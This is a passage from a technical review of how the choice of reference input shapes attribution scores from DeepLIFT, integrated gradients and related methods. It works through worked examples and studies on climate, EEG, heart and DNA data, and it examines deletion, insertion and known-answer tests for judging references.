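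Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give the two networks identical scores, a requirement they call input invariance. Plain gradients met this requirement, but gradient × input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero reference and passed with a black one, defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. The all-zero reference changed from black to white between the two networks because the second network's inputs code white as zero.

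Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but it behaves the same way on the small ReLU network. Subtracting 1 from both inputs turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), where the adjusted network, relu(x₁ + x₂ + 1), still outputs 1. If the user keeps (0, 0) as the reference, the input equals the reference and both scores fall from 0.5 to 0. If the user also shifts the reference to (−1, −1), both scores remain 0.5.

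This holds for any constant shift and any network. The difference-from-reference stays the same because (x + m) − (r + m) = x − r. The first-layer sums on the reference also stay the same, so every reference activation and multiplier does too. Both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore satisfy input invariance whenever the reference shifts with the data.

The researchers also tried non-uniform shifts. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, integrated gradients failed with the black reference too, and checks appeared in the explanation of a digit. The black reference is a uniform image of the lowest pixel value, so it doesn't match a black image with the checkerboard added. In another test, they calculated a shift that would make a drawing of a cat appear in the gradient × input explanation for one chosen digit, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit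 stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the explanations from integrated gradients, with both the zero and the black reference. Of the reference-based methods they tried, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from correlations in the data, was unaffected.

Whether this counts against reference-based methods depends on whether one considers the choice of reference part of the method. Adding the same cat to the reference would remove it from the explanation, so the fault lies in the fixed recipe for the reference ("all zeros" or "the lowest pixel value"), not in how the method divides up the output. But a user who receives a network without a record of how the data was prepared may be unable to tell which shift to apply. Kindermans and colleagues point out that people would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in an audio or language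 model. Researchers who report a zero reference should at least state what zero means in their coding of the data.

### Experiments that change only the reference

Several studies have kept the network and the method fixed and changed only the reference. Most of them used integrated gradients.

The Lorenz-63 system is a set of three equations often used as a standard test case for chaos. Its state traces a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes, crossing from one to the other at irregular times. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026), Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They applied integrated gradients to states all along the path, first with the average state as the reference and then with an extreme state at the far left of the left lobe.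 For each of the three input variables, they summed the absolute scores across the three predicted variables and mapped the result.

With the average state as the reference, the maps showed similar scores in the two lobes. With the extreme state as the reference, scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the centre and the right lobe, where the differences-from-reference were largest. Higgs and colleagues conclude that a variable may appear important just because it is the one furthest from its reference value. They show the change in maps but do not quantify it.

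They did not test DeepLIFT, but part of their result must also hold for it. The Rescale rule's ratio for a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so the multipliers stay bounded as the input approaches the reference. Contributions must therefore shrink towards zero there, as they did with integrated gradients. The map could have a different shape further from the reference.

Higgs and colleagues also tried Shapley values with two kinds of reference. When they replaced the average state with real states close to the one they were explaining, the scores came to resemble a map of plain gradients, with high values for two of the variables around the crossing between the lobes. A nearby reference makes the differences small, so the comparison is similar to the one behind a gradient.

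*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) found much less sensitivity to the reference in networks trained on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers trained five networks on different splits of 70 people with depression and 70 healthy people. On average, the networks classified 91 per cent of the held-out participants correctly. The researchers ran integrated gradients on 4,000 two-second segments with an all-zero reference and with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. For each reference, they ranked the 19 recording channels by average absolute score. They report that the rankings agreed closely in every split, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

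This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The researchers had rescaled every channel to a mean of zero, so an all-zero reference and noise centred on the mean have the same average level. They also averaged each channel's scores over time before ranking, so the moments credited within a channel could change completely without affecting its rank. They describe the second reference as noise in their methods section but as "subject-specific local baselines" in their results section, so it is not entirely clear what they compared.

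Šarčević and Frid also used Deep SHAP, a method that builds on DeepLIFT and averages its scores over several references. They used a single set of 40 random training segments as references in each split, so the study cannot show how the scores depend on the reference. Deep SHAP's channel rankings agreed only modestly with those of the other methods (tau between 0.36 and 0.44), whereas tau between integrated gradients and another gradient-based method was 0.93. The researchers attributed the gap to the methods' different assumptions. But Deep SHAP also used different references from integrated gradients, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

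For a signal that repeats, the timing of the reference can affect the scores. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) apply integrated gradients to heart recordings. They reject an all-zero reference because no heart produces such a signal, and use a recording of the person at rest instead. If the resting heartbeat starts at a different point in its cycle, the scores include spurious differences. Suppose the input is (0, 5, 0, 0) and the reference is the same pulse one step later, (0, 0, 5, 0). The differences are 0, 5, −5 and 0, so with a linear model with equal weights, two positions get large scores even though the pulses are identical. The same arithmetic applies to DeepLIFT. Getnet and colleagues address the misalignment by shifting the resting recording until it best matches the input.

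### The geoscience comparison

The clearest test that includes DeepLIFT comes from climate science. Mamalakis and colleagues used 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of eight and five ReLUs, to take one simulation's temperature map for a year and predict that year's global temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this well, the network has to detect the warming common to every simulation and ignore each one's natural fluctuations. Its average error on simulations held back from training was about 0.07 °C.

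They then explained a single prediction, 15.4 °C for a 2022 map, under four references. They used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP.

| Reference map | Output on the reference | Total to divide | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
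| Year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Summation-to-delta explains the third column and the mostly negative scores under the warmer 2070–2100 reference. The last column shows that the pattern of the scores changes as well as their size. The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the reference is the nineteenth-century climate, but not when it is 0 °C everywhere. Many parts of the deep tropics matter only when the reference is 0 °C, because the tropics are already warm in the other references.

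A large difference-from-reference did not always produce a large score. The 2025 map showed a strong temperature pattern in the tropical Pacific from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural fluctuation, but the explanation did not highlight that area. The high latitudes had warmed a lot since 1850–1880 and also received low scores. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to ignore regions with strong natural variation. The multipliers there were close to zero, so the choice of reference had little effect on the scores.

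Deep SHAP's results also count as DeepLIFT results here. According to the kundajelab notes, the standard Deep SHAP software is identical to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for networks made only of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities. The climate network is of this kind, and with a single reference there is nothing to average. Deep SHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical maps under all four references. Mamalakis and colleagues think this is because the network is simple and the task nearly linear, so the agreement may not extend to larger networks. The study also covers only one map and one network.

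They conclude from the comparison that anyone comparing attribution methods should use the same reference for all of them. Otherwise a difference between references can look like a difference between methods, as may have happened with the EEG recordings.

They also suggest that classifiers need only one uninformative reference, because the classes already supply the alternatives to compare. The CIFAR-10 maps give reason to doubt this, since that network was a classifier and its explanations still changed between a black and a blurred reference. The classes determine which outputs to compare, but each pixel must still be compared with a reference value.

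### From integrated gradients to DeepLIFT

Some conclusions about integrated gradients apply exactly to DeepLIFT. With either method, a feature gets a score of zero when it equals its reference value, and shifting the input and the reference together doesn't change the scores. In a linear model or a single ReLU, the two methods give identical scores.

For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods matched closely on most of their models, which is encouraging, and according to the kundajelab notes, the DeepLIFT authors had a similar experience. But agreement under one reference does not show that the two methods respond the same way when the reference changes.

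An all-zero reference is a special case. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling an input up from zero scales every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way and the gradient is constant. Integrated gradients then equals gradient × input, and so does DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The network relu(relu(x₁) − x₂) has no biases. At the input (2, 1) its output is 1, and the two methods respond differently when the reference moves away from zero:

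| Reference | Output on the reference | Rescale rule | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

With the second reference, x₁ rises by 3 but the inner ReLU rises only from 0 to 2, which gives a multiplier of 2/3. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the contribution of x₁ is still 2. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along the line from (−1, 0) to (2, 1). The output stays at 0 for the first half of that line, so the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Changing the reference therefore changes the integrated gradients scores here but not DeepLIFT's.

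DeepLIFT and integrated gradients may give different scores on DNA because integrated gradients evaluates the network on mixtures of the real sequence and the reference. Shrikumar warns that networks can behave chaotically on these mixtures, and the slides suggest that this may be why integrated gradients sometimes does worse than gradient × input on DNA. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the input and the reference. If both are real or shuffled sequences, neither contains a blend of two letters at one position, so instability in integrated gradients doesn't necessarily affect DeepLIFT.

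The inference is also unreliable for DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which divides credit differently from the Rescale rule even in small networks. This matters in genomics, where the kundajelab software by default applies RevealCancel to the dense layers and Rescale only to the convolutional ones.

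## Ways of choosing a reference and of testing the choice

Researchers have proposed many ways to build a reference for images, DNA and other data. Most were designed for integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT can use any method that produces an input or a set of inputs. Testing whether one method is better than another is much harder, because nobody knows the correct scores for most real networks.

### Constant, blurred and noisy images

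Sturmfels and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a reference image in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The faults they describe arise mostly from using the difference between the input and the reference, so DeepLIFT has them too.

A reference image of a single colour gives no credit to pixels that already have that colour. The maximum-distance reference avoids this by moving each pixel value to whichever end of the allowed range is further away. If values run from 0 to 1, then 0.2 becomes 1 and 0.7 becomes 0, so every difference is at least 0.5. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it still contains a lot of information about the original, which makes it a poor substitute for missing information.

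A blurred reference replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. People readily see a blurred picture as missing information, but using one as the reference favours edges and fine detail, as in the CIFAR-10 maps. The user also has to choose the width of the blur. A narrow blur leaves the object recognisable, while a very wide one produces a nearly constant image, which gives little or no importance to pixels close to its own colour.

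A reference can also be made from noise, in two ways. A uniform reference draws every pixel value at random from the allowed range. A Gaussian reference adds random noise to the photograph itself, at a strength the user sets. With either method, some pixels will land close to their actual values by chance and get almost no credit, so a single noise image leaves random gaps in the explanation. Both methods also treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

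### Letter frequencies and shuffled DNA

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper set every position of its DNA reference to the background frequencies of the four letters. This method needs only one reference, and every letter differs from it, so no position automatically scores zero. But the network was not trained on positions that are, for example, 30 per cent A and 20 per cent C, so its response to them is extrapolation.

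Shuffling the explained sequence produces a reference made of real letters. Geneticists usually prefer a dinucleotide shuffle, which preserves the count of each pair of adjacent letters. For example, AACGAT can become ACGAAT, because both contain the pairs AA, AC, CG, GA and AT exactly once. According to *Tutorial A3* in the documentation for tangermeme, a genomics software library, this matters because the pair CG plays a part in DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. The shuffle preserves the counts of such pairs but breaks up the longer motifs that proteins bind to.

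The tutorial recommends a reference that is biologically plausible and for which the network does not predict the activity of interest. A shuffled sequence usually meets both conditions, though a motif can reappear by chance. Shuffling also assumes that the order of the letters matters. A shuffled reference has the same overall proportion of G and C as the original sequence, so the explanation cannot reveal whether the network relies on that proportion.

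One shuffle is not enough because, with four letters in roughly equal numbers, about a quarter of the positions in a shuffled sequence will have the same letter as in the original, and those positions score exactly zero. tangermeme illustrates this with a random sequence of 2,000 letters containing two copies of a ten-letter motif. With a single shuffle, several letters in the second copy scored zero. As the number of shuffles rose to 2, 5, 20 and 50, the scores of the two copies became more alike, and each increase made less difference.

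A user can also shuffle only the region of interest. Letters outside that region then score zero, even if they affect the network's output.

### Averaging over many references

Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each reference and averages the scores. If Cᵢ(x, r) is the contribution of feature i to the output on input x with reference r, and there are K references r₁, …, r_K, the averaged contribution is

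(1/K) × [Cᵢ(x, r₁) + … + Cᵢ(x, r_K)].

Summation-to-delta holds for each reference, so the averaged contributions add up to the output on x minus the average output over the references. The computation grows in proportion to K, the number of references.

*Expected Gradients* applies the same idea to integrated gradients. For a network F, the score of feature i is

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ],

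where E is an average over references r drawn from a chosen population and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample combines a random reference with a random point on the line from that reference to the input. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this converges more slowly than integrated gradients with a single reference, because the samples have to cover a whole population as well as a line.

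It might seem simpler to average the references first and run DeepLIFT once. In a linear model, this gives the same answer. The contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the average of that expression over the references depends only on the average of rᵢ. In a nonlinear network the multiplier also changes with the reference, so the two procedures can disagree. The network y = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) provides an example:

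| Reference | Output on the reference | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0), the average reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the scores from the two references gives −0.25 and 0.75, but scoring against the average reference gives 0 and 1. The totals also differ (0.5 and 1) because the average output on the two references is 0.5, while the output on their average is 0.

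The two DNA recipes differ in the same way. Averaging many shuffled copies of a sequence position by position gives approximately the sequence's letter frequencies at every position. The background-frequency reference is therefore close to an average of the shuffled references, while Deep SHAP with shuffled sequences averages the scores computed from each reference.

Averaging scores across references can also hide disagreement between them. In the table, x₁ raised the output compared with (0, 0) and lowered it compared with (2, 0). The average score of −0.25 describes neither comparison, so a user may want to check how much the scores vary between references before relying on their mean.

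The user still has to choose the population. Samples from the training data are a popular choice because they are realistic and don't require the user to decide what an empty input looks like. They also fill the gaps left by single references, since the sampled images are unlikely to all have the same colour at a given pixel. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue against this choice in *GANMEX* because objects appear in different places in different photographs, so an average over training images often resembles an image of a single colour. They also note that Deep SHAP users often use only one reference to save memory, in which case there is no averaging.

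### References from another class

A random training example used as the reference may belong to the same class as the input. Comparing the two then does little to explain why the network chose that class, so several methods use a reference from a different class.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that detect cancer in scanned microscope slides of tissue. Software cuts each slide into patches, a network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a classifier labels the slide. For a slide with a tumour, the reference is a sample of patches from 30 tumour-free slides. The researchers rejected a list of zeros because it might have an unintended meaning to the classifier, and the average patch because it tends to favour the most common class.

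This recipe is suited to finding what separates a tumour slide from healthy ones. It works less well if the slides also differ in other ways, such as how strongly the laboratory stained them, because the difference-from-reference includes those differences too. With more than two classes, the user has to choose which other class to compare with.

Shih and colleagues try to remove irrelevant differences by generating the reference. To explain why a network chose "apple" and not "orange", they look for the realistic picture of an orange that is closest to the apple in the photograph. For an input x and a target class t, the reference is the image r that minimises

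‖x − r‖ − log R(r) − log Sₜ(r),

where ‖x − r‖ is the distance between the two images, R(r) is the probability that r is a realistic image, and Sₜ(r) is the classifier's probability for the target class. Each term prevents a particular failure. Without the realism term, the reference could be a tiny, meaningless alteration that fools the classifier. Without the distance term, the reference could be an orange in a different position against a different background.

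Shih and colleagues approximate this image with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. They started from StarGAN, which also trains a network to check that the generated image belongs to the requested class. They replaced that network with the classifier they wanted to explain and added a penalty for differences from the original image. In a test on coloured digits whose colour was unrelated to their class, the penalty kept the colour the same.

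For a handwritten 0 and the target class 6, the generated reference keeps the curve on the left of the 0, erases the top right corner and closes a loop at the bottom. The scores then highlight the strokes that would have to change to make a 6. An all-zero reference produced nearly the same explanation whichever target digit the user chose. The nearest real 6 in the training data was usually a worse reference than the generated one, because even the closest training image can be very different from the input.

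The recipe requires training a GAN for each classifier, and its success depends on the number of classes, the number and size of the images, and the difficulty of the task. The generator also affects the explanation. If it changes the background while turning an apple into an orange, the background can receive credit.

### A reference set by the prediction

*FRInGe* specifies what the network should predict on the reference, then searches for an image that gives this prediction. The target prediction gives every class the same probability, much like the maximum-entropy reference described earlier, but the user can set a different target, such as a tie between two classes. Starting from the photograph, the method alters the pixels in small steps that move the prediction towards the target, and it adds up gradients along the way.

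DeepLIFT doesn't collect gradients along a path, so it could use only the final image. That image may not produce the target prediction. In one set of trials with ResNet-50, a common image network, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and the target averaged 2.4, where 0 is a perfect match. This is about what it would be if the network had divided its probability evenly among only 88 of the 1,000 classes. Limiting how far the pixels could move at each step made the integration more accurate but usually increased the divergence.

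A simple version of the method could change the network's prediction substantially while the photograph still looked almost the same. Such an image is neutral for the network, but a person would hardly see it as missing information. The researchers therefore added terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes, which assumes something about how images should look. Their full method took between 44 and 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

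### Judging by appearance

With so many ways to choose a reference, users need some way to compare them. According to tangermeme's tutorial, probably no one knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate references.

The easiest way to choose a reference is to look at the explanations and pick the reference whose explanation best highlights the object. Sturmfels and colleagues show that this can mislead, using handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner reveals the correct digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected Gradients, with training images as references, highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network, highlighted the digit, and its output looked more convincing.

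Much of the support for image references is of this kind. When Shih and colleagues applied DeepLIFT and integrated gradients to a classifier of apples and oranges, blurred references highlighted the edges of the fruit, while generated references highlighted the whole fruit. They preferred the generated references because apples and oranges differ in colour and not in shape. It is reasonable to guess that the classifier relied on colour, but they did not establish this independently.

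Another test compares the explanations of a trained network with those of a randomised one. Shih and colleagues replaced the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. With an all-zero reference, the maps from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit. Only the strokes differ from this black reference, so only they can receive credit, whatever the weights are. With generated references, the maps degraded as more layers were randomised.

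But part of that success comes from the reference. The generator depends on the classifier, so randomising the classifier also changes the reference. When the researchers used a GAN trained without the classifier, the references looked similar but the maps hardly changed under randomisation. Passing the test therefore shows that the explanation depends on the classifier, but not that it describes the classifier correctly. Failing the test is not conclusive either. Sturmfels and colleagues constructed digits with scattered noise that encoded the class, and an accurate network and an untrained one produced similar-looking explanations for them.

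### Deletion and insertion tests

A more quantitative test checks whether the features with the highest scores affect the output most. A *deletion* test replaces the highest-scoring feature, then the next highest, and so on, recording the output after each step. For a network F with d features, the result is

F(x with the top feature replaced) + F(x with the top two replaced) + … + F(x with all d replaced).

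A lower total is better because it means the output fell quickly. An *insertion* test starts with an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the actual features in order of score. In this test, a quick rise in the output is better.

Both tests have to replace the features they remove with something, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference. If we use either test to choose between references, we have to make that choice before we can run the test.

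A linear model shows how serious this is. Take the earlier example of y = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 4), where y is 10. DeepLIFT ranks x₁ first with a reference of (0, 0) and x₂ first with (1, 0), so a deletion test removes the features in a different order. We can score each order with either reference as the replacement:

| Reference used by DeepLIFT | Order of removal | Deletion total, replacing with (0, 0) | Deletion total, replacing with (1, 0) |
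|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁, then x₂ | 4 + 0 = 4 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| (1, 0) | x₂, then x₁ | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

In a deletion test on a linear model, no reference does better than the one that also supplies the replacement values. Replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the contribution DeepLIFT assigns under reference r. An early drop counts in every later step, so the best order removes the largest contributions first. The test can therefore only confirm the reference that the tester has already chosen as the replacement.

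Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that four attribution methods achieve the best possible deletion score on a linear model when zeros replace the removed features. The methods are gradient × input, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference, occlusion (which sets one feature at a time to zero) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks). All four rank the features by wᵢxᵢ.

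Their second proof concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features. They conclude that plain gradients, which rank features by weight, now score best, but they appear to have the direction of the ranking reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and the total is lowest when the smallest weights come first. Plain gradients put the largest weights first, so they get the worst score. The main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ when removed features are set to zero and only on wᵢ when noise is added.

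The choice also matters in deep networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 using more than 2,000 photographs. Their replacements included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods under deletion varied greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could pick one that favours a particular method. The ranking was similarly unstable in a vision transformer, which has a different design.

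Insertion gave steadier rankings on ResNet-50. But about 80 per cent of its score came from images far from the training data in the network's representation, because the test starts with an image containing only replacement values. The steadiness may therefore reflect how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data again. Most of the deletion score comes from images closer to the training data.

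Tests of references show the same bias, favouring a reference that matches the values used to replace deleted pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise generally did best, but a blurred reference did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. When they removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, every reference did only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most objects are near the middle of the picture.

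*FRInGe* reports a similar pattern. Its insertion and deletion tests used blurred replacements, and the leading competitor was BlurIG, a form of integrated gradients that follows progressively blurred versions of the image. On ResNet-18, BlurIG scored 0.56 for insertion and the paper's own method scored 0.49. The researchers suggest that BlurIG may have led because its blurring matches the test's. Their method did best on a different measure, which also accounts for the size of the scores but used the same blurred images.

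The test in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* is closer to circular, because it starts with patches from slides of the opposite class, the same kind that make up the reference, and replaces them with patches from the slide being explained. On breast cancer slides, with the established classifier CLAM, the new method scored 0.950 for how quickly the correct diagnosis appeared. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.891 with the same reference, so the improvement came from the method, not the reference. Plain gradients, which use no reference, scored 0.893. Vu and colleagues did not test any method with a different reference, so their results cannot show that an opposite-class reference is better than zeros or average patches.

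### A replacement made for the network

Picard and colleagues argue that replacement values should remove information without producing an image unlike anything in the training data. None of the usual replacements met both requirements. ResNet-50 assigned several of them to a class with high confidence, even though a person would see only a flat colour or noise.

Their alternative is an image that produces zero activations in the network's last hidden layer, so the output depends only on the final layer's bias terms. To find such an image, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the training data and adjust only how the frequencies line up. This keeps the image somewhat natural. The resulting images looked very different for different networks, which supports the view that an image empty for one network may not be empty for another.

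Picard and colleagues also considered using a generative model to fill in the removed parts of an image, as photo-editing software does. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a test removes the snow, the generative model is likely to fill the gap with more snow, which restores the information the test removed. They conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the individual image.

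Their image balanced the two properties better than the usual replacements. However, they measured how much information was removed by the size of the network's outputs, and an image that silences the last hidden layer scores well on that measure almost by construction. They have not shown that the image leads to correct rankings of attribution methods. It could also serve as a DeepLIFT reference, but a deletion test using the same image would then be biased towards that reference, as in the linear model.

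Retraining is another way to avoid unfamiliar images. A researcher removes the highest-scoring features from all the training and test data, trains a new network and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. But the new network can learn to use other features. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that feature may not reduce accuracy, even though the explanation was right.

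### Tests with a known answer

The best evidence would come from data where the researcher knows which features matter. Shih and colleagues came close to this with images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. They trained a classifier with a separate class for each combination of object and scene. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, an explanation of why the network chose one over the other should highlight the part that differs.

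They divided the average score in the shared area by the average score in the area that differed, ignoring signs. A lower ratio is better. These are the results for integrated gradients with two references, and for Expected Gradients with references drawn from the target class:

| What differed between the classes | All-zero reference | Generated reference | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
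| Object | 0.711 | 0.459 | 0.610 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.027 | 1.074 |
| Overall | 1.591 | 0.747 | 0.846 |

The generated reference did best, but when the scene differed, it still gave slightly more credit per pixel to the shared object than to the scene. The measure also favours references that resemble the input. A generated reference is meant to leave the shared area unchanged, and unchanged pixels cannot receive credit, so it could score well even if the classifier made some use of that area. The table did not include DeepLIFT.

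Regulatory DNA allows a more direct test of DeepLIFT. Researchers rarely know which letters matter in a real sequence, and *inMOTIFin* (2025), a paper on simulating such sequences, notes that developers commonly test their tools on simulated ones. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2021), by Prakash and by Shrikumar and Kundaje, who had also developed DeepLIFT, describes simulations that keep some of the genome's complexity.

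The researchers started from stretches of 400 letters of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell types. Software located the known and newly discovered motifs in each stretch. The researchers then applied a dinucleotide shuffle to the whole sequence and put the motifs back in their original positions. The shuffle destroyed any undetected motifs, while the detected ones kept their natural spacing and combinations. Sequences accessible only in other cell types served as negative examples. They also kept their own motifs in shuffled backgrounds, so a network could not succeed just by detecting the presence of a motif.

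For each cell type, the researchers trained two networks, starting from the published models DeepSEA Beluga and Basset. Given a random positive sequence and a random negative one, the ten networks ranked the positive one higher between 77 and 85 per cent of the time. The researchers compared 19 versions of attribution methods on the 10,000 sequences in each cell type that the Beluga network most confidently classed as positive. They ranked the positions in each sequence by the absolute size of their scores and measured how well this ranking placed letters inside motifs ahead of the others.

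DeepLIFT consistently found the motifs better with shuffled references than with references of all zeros or letter frequencies. Its performance improved with more shuffles, levelling off after 20. Using RevealCancel in the dense layers instead of the Rescale rule everywhere made little difference compared with changing the reference, though RevealCancel did slightly better on the Basset networks. The small difference is useful to know about because much of the available software supports only the Rescale rule.

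For similar DNA networks, these results support using 20 dinucleotide-shuffled references and explaining, as the researchers did, the sum that enters the final sigmoid. With those references, DeepLIFT was generally the best method in the comparison. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, and increasing its steps from 10 to 20 hardly helped. The network's output on mixtures of the real and shuffled sequences sometimes moved away from its output on the real sequence before returning to it, which supports Shrikumar's warning about such mixtures.

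Averaging the scores over shuffled references worked better than using the letter-frequency reference, even though that reference is roughly the average of the shuffled sequences. One likely reason is that the networks had seen only whole letters in training, while the letter-frequency reference mixes letters at each position. The difference could also come from averaging over a nonlinear network, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

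Shuffled sequences are the only recipe here that has beaten other references with DeepLIFT in a test where the researchers knew where the relevant features were. The test with pasted images partly supports generated references, but it used integrated gradients. The evidence for blurred and maximum-distance images comes mainly from how the explanations look or from tests with an arbitrary replacement. The only evidence for the opposite-class recipe is a test built from the same kind of patches.

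The DNA benchmark, though, could favor a shuffled reference. The researchers made the simulated backgrounds by dinucleotide shuffling, so a shuffled reference closely resembles the sequence around the motifs in the training data. It would not have this advantage on real DNA, which contains repeats and other patterns that shuffling destroys.

The known answer also describes the sequence rather than what the network learned. If a network had learned to ignore a motif in a certain position, a correct explanation would give that motif little credit and score worse as a result. Prakash and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why in-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records the effect on the output, did slightly worse than DeepLIFT. They suggest that a more advanced simulation could specify the context in which each motif counts.

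## How credit passes through one max-pooling layer

The shuffled sequences that worked best as references for DNA produce activations that vary by position, while an all-zero or letter-frequency reference is the same at every position. The linear and Rescale rules satisfy summation-to-delta with either kind of reference. Max-pooling has several alternative rules, and the simplest can violate summation-to-delta when the reference varies within a window.

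### Why max is harder than a ReLU

A ReLU has only one input, so summation-to-delta assigns it the entire change in output. A weighted sum has several inputs, but each adds its own term regardless of the others. In a max, the effect of one input depends on the others. Raising an input from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3 if all the others are at 0, but has no effect if one of them is at 5.

The unit with the largest value can also differ between the reference and the input. For example, a window of two units with output y = max(a, b) might have (a, b) = (5, 0) on the reference and (0, 3) on the input. The changes from reference to input are then Δa = −5, Δb = 3 and Δy = 3 − 5 = −2.

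Here are the scores under five rules:

| Rule | Multiplier of a | Multiplier of b | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 2016 pooling rule | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Two-winner rule | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Segment rule (same as integrated gradients here) | 0.625 | 0.375 | −3.125 | +1.125 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | −2 |

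Only the gradient rule gives the wrong total. The other four rules give the right total but differ on whether b raised the output, lowered it or had no effect.

### The gradient rule

Let the window contain units x₁, …, xₙ, and let w be the unit that is largest on the input. The gradient rule is the ordinary derivative of the max:

m(x_w→y) = 1, and m(xᵢ→y) = 0 for every other unit.

Ancona and colleagues' method of computing DeepLIFT follows this rule because it overrides only the derivatives of one-input nonlinearities. It treats pooling as a set of connections and blocks those from units that don't have the maximum value. Which connections are blocked depends on the input, and a different connection may have been open on the reference. In the example, b receives credit for its whole rise from 0 to 3, as if y had also started at 0, but y started at 5, the value of a.

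Layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method with an implicit reference of zero, also sends the signal back to the location whose activation passed through the pooling layer, as Shrikumar and colleagues note in the 2016 preprint. Because every unit's reference is fixed at zero, this causes no error in the total credit.

### The 2016 pooling rule

The preprint's own rule for max-pooling also credits only the unit that is largest on the input, but it adjusts the multiplier to make the total come out right:

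m(xᵢ→y) = Δy/Δxᵢ if xᵢ = y on the input, and 0 otherwise.

This amounts to applying the Rescale rule to the winning unit. In the preprint's one-line proof, multiplying Δy/Δxᵢ by Δxᵢ gives Δy, and every other unit contributes zero. In the example, b contributes −2, so the rule attributes a fall in y to a rise in b. But raising one input of a max can never lower the output. If b had stayed at 0, y would have fallen further, to 0.

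The proof also requires the winner to be unique and to have changed. If the input were (3, 3), both units would pass the test xᵢ = y and each would contribute −2, for a total of −4. According to the preprint, programmers can use the gradient instead, which avoids the problem when the software picks a single winner.

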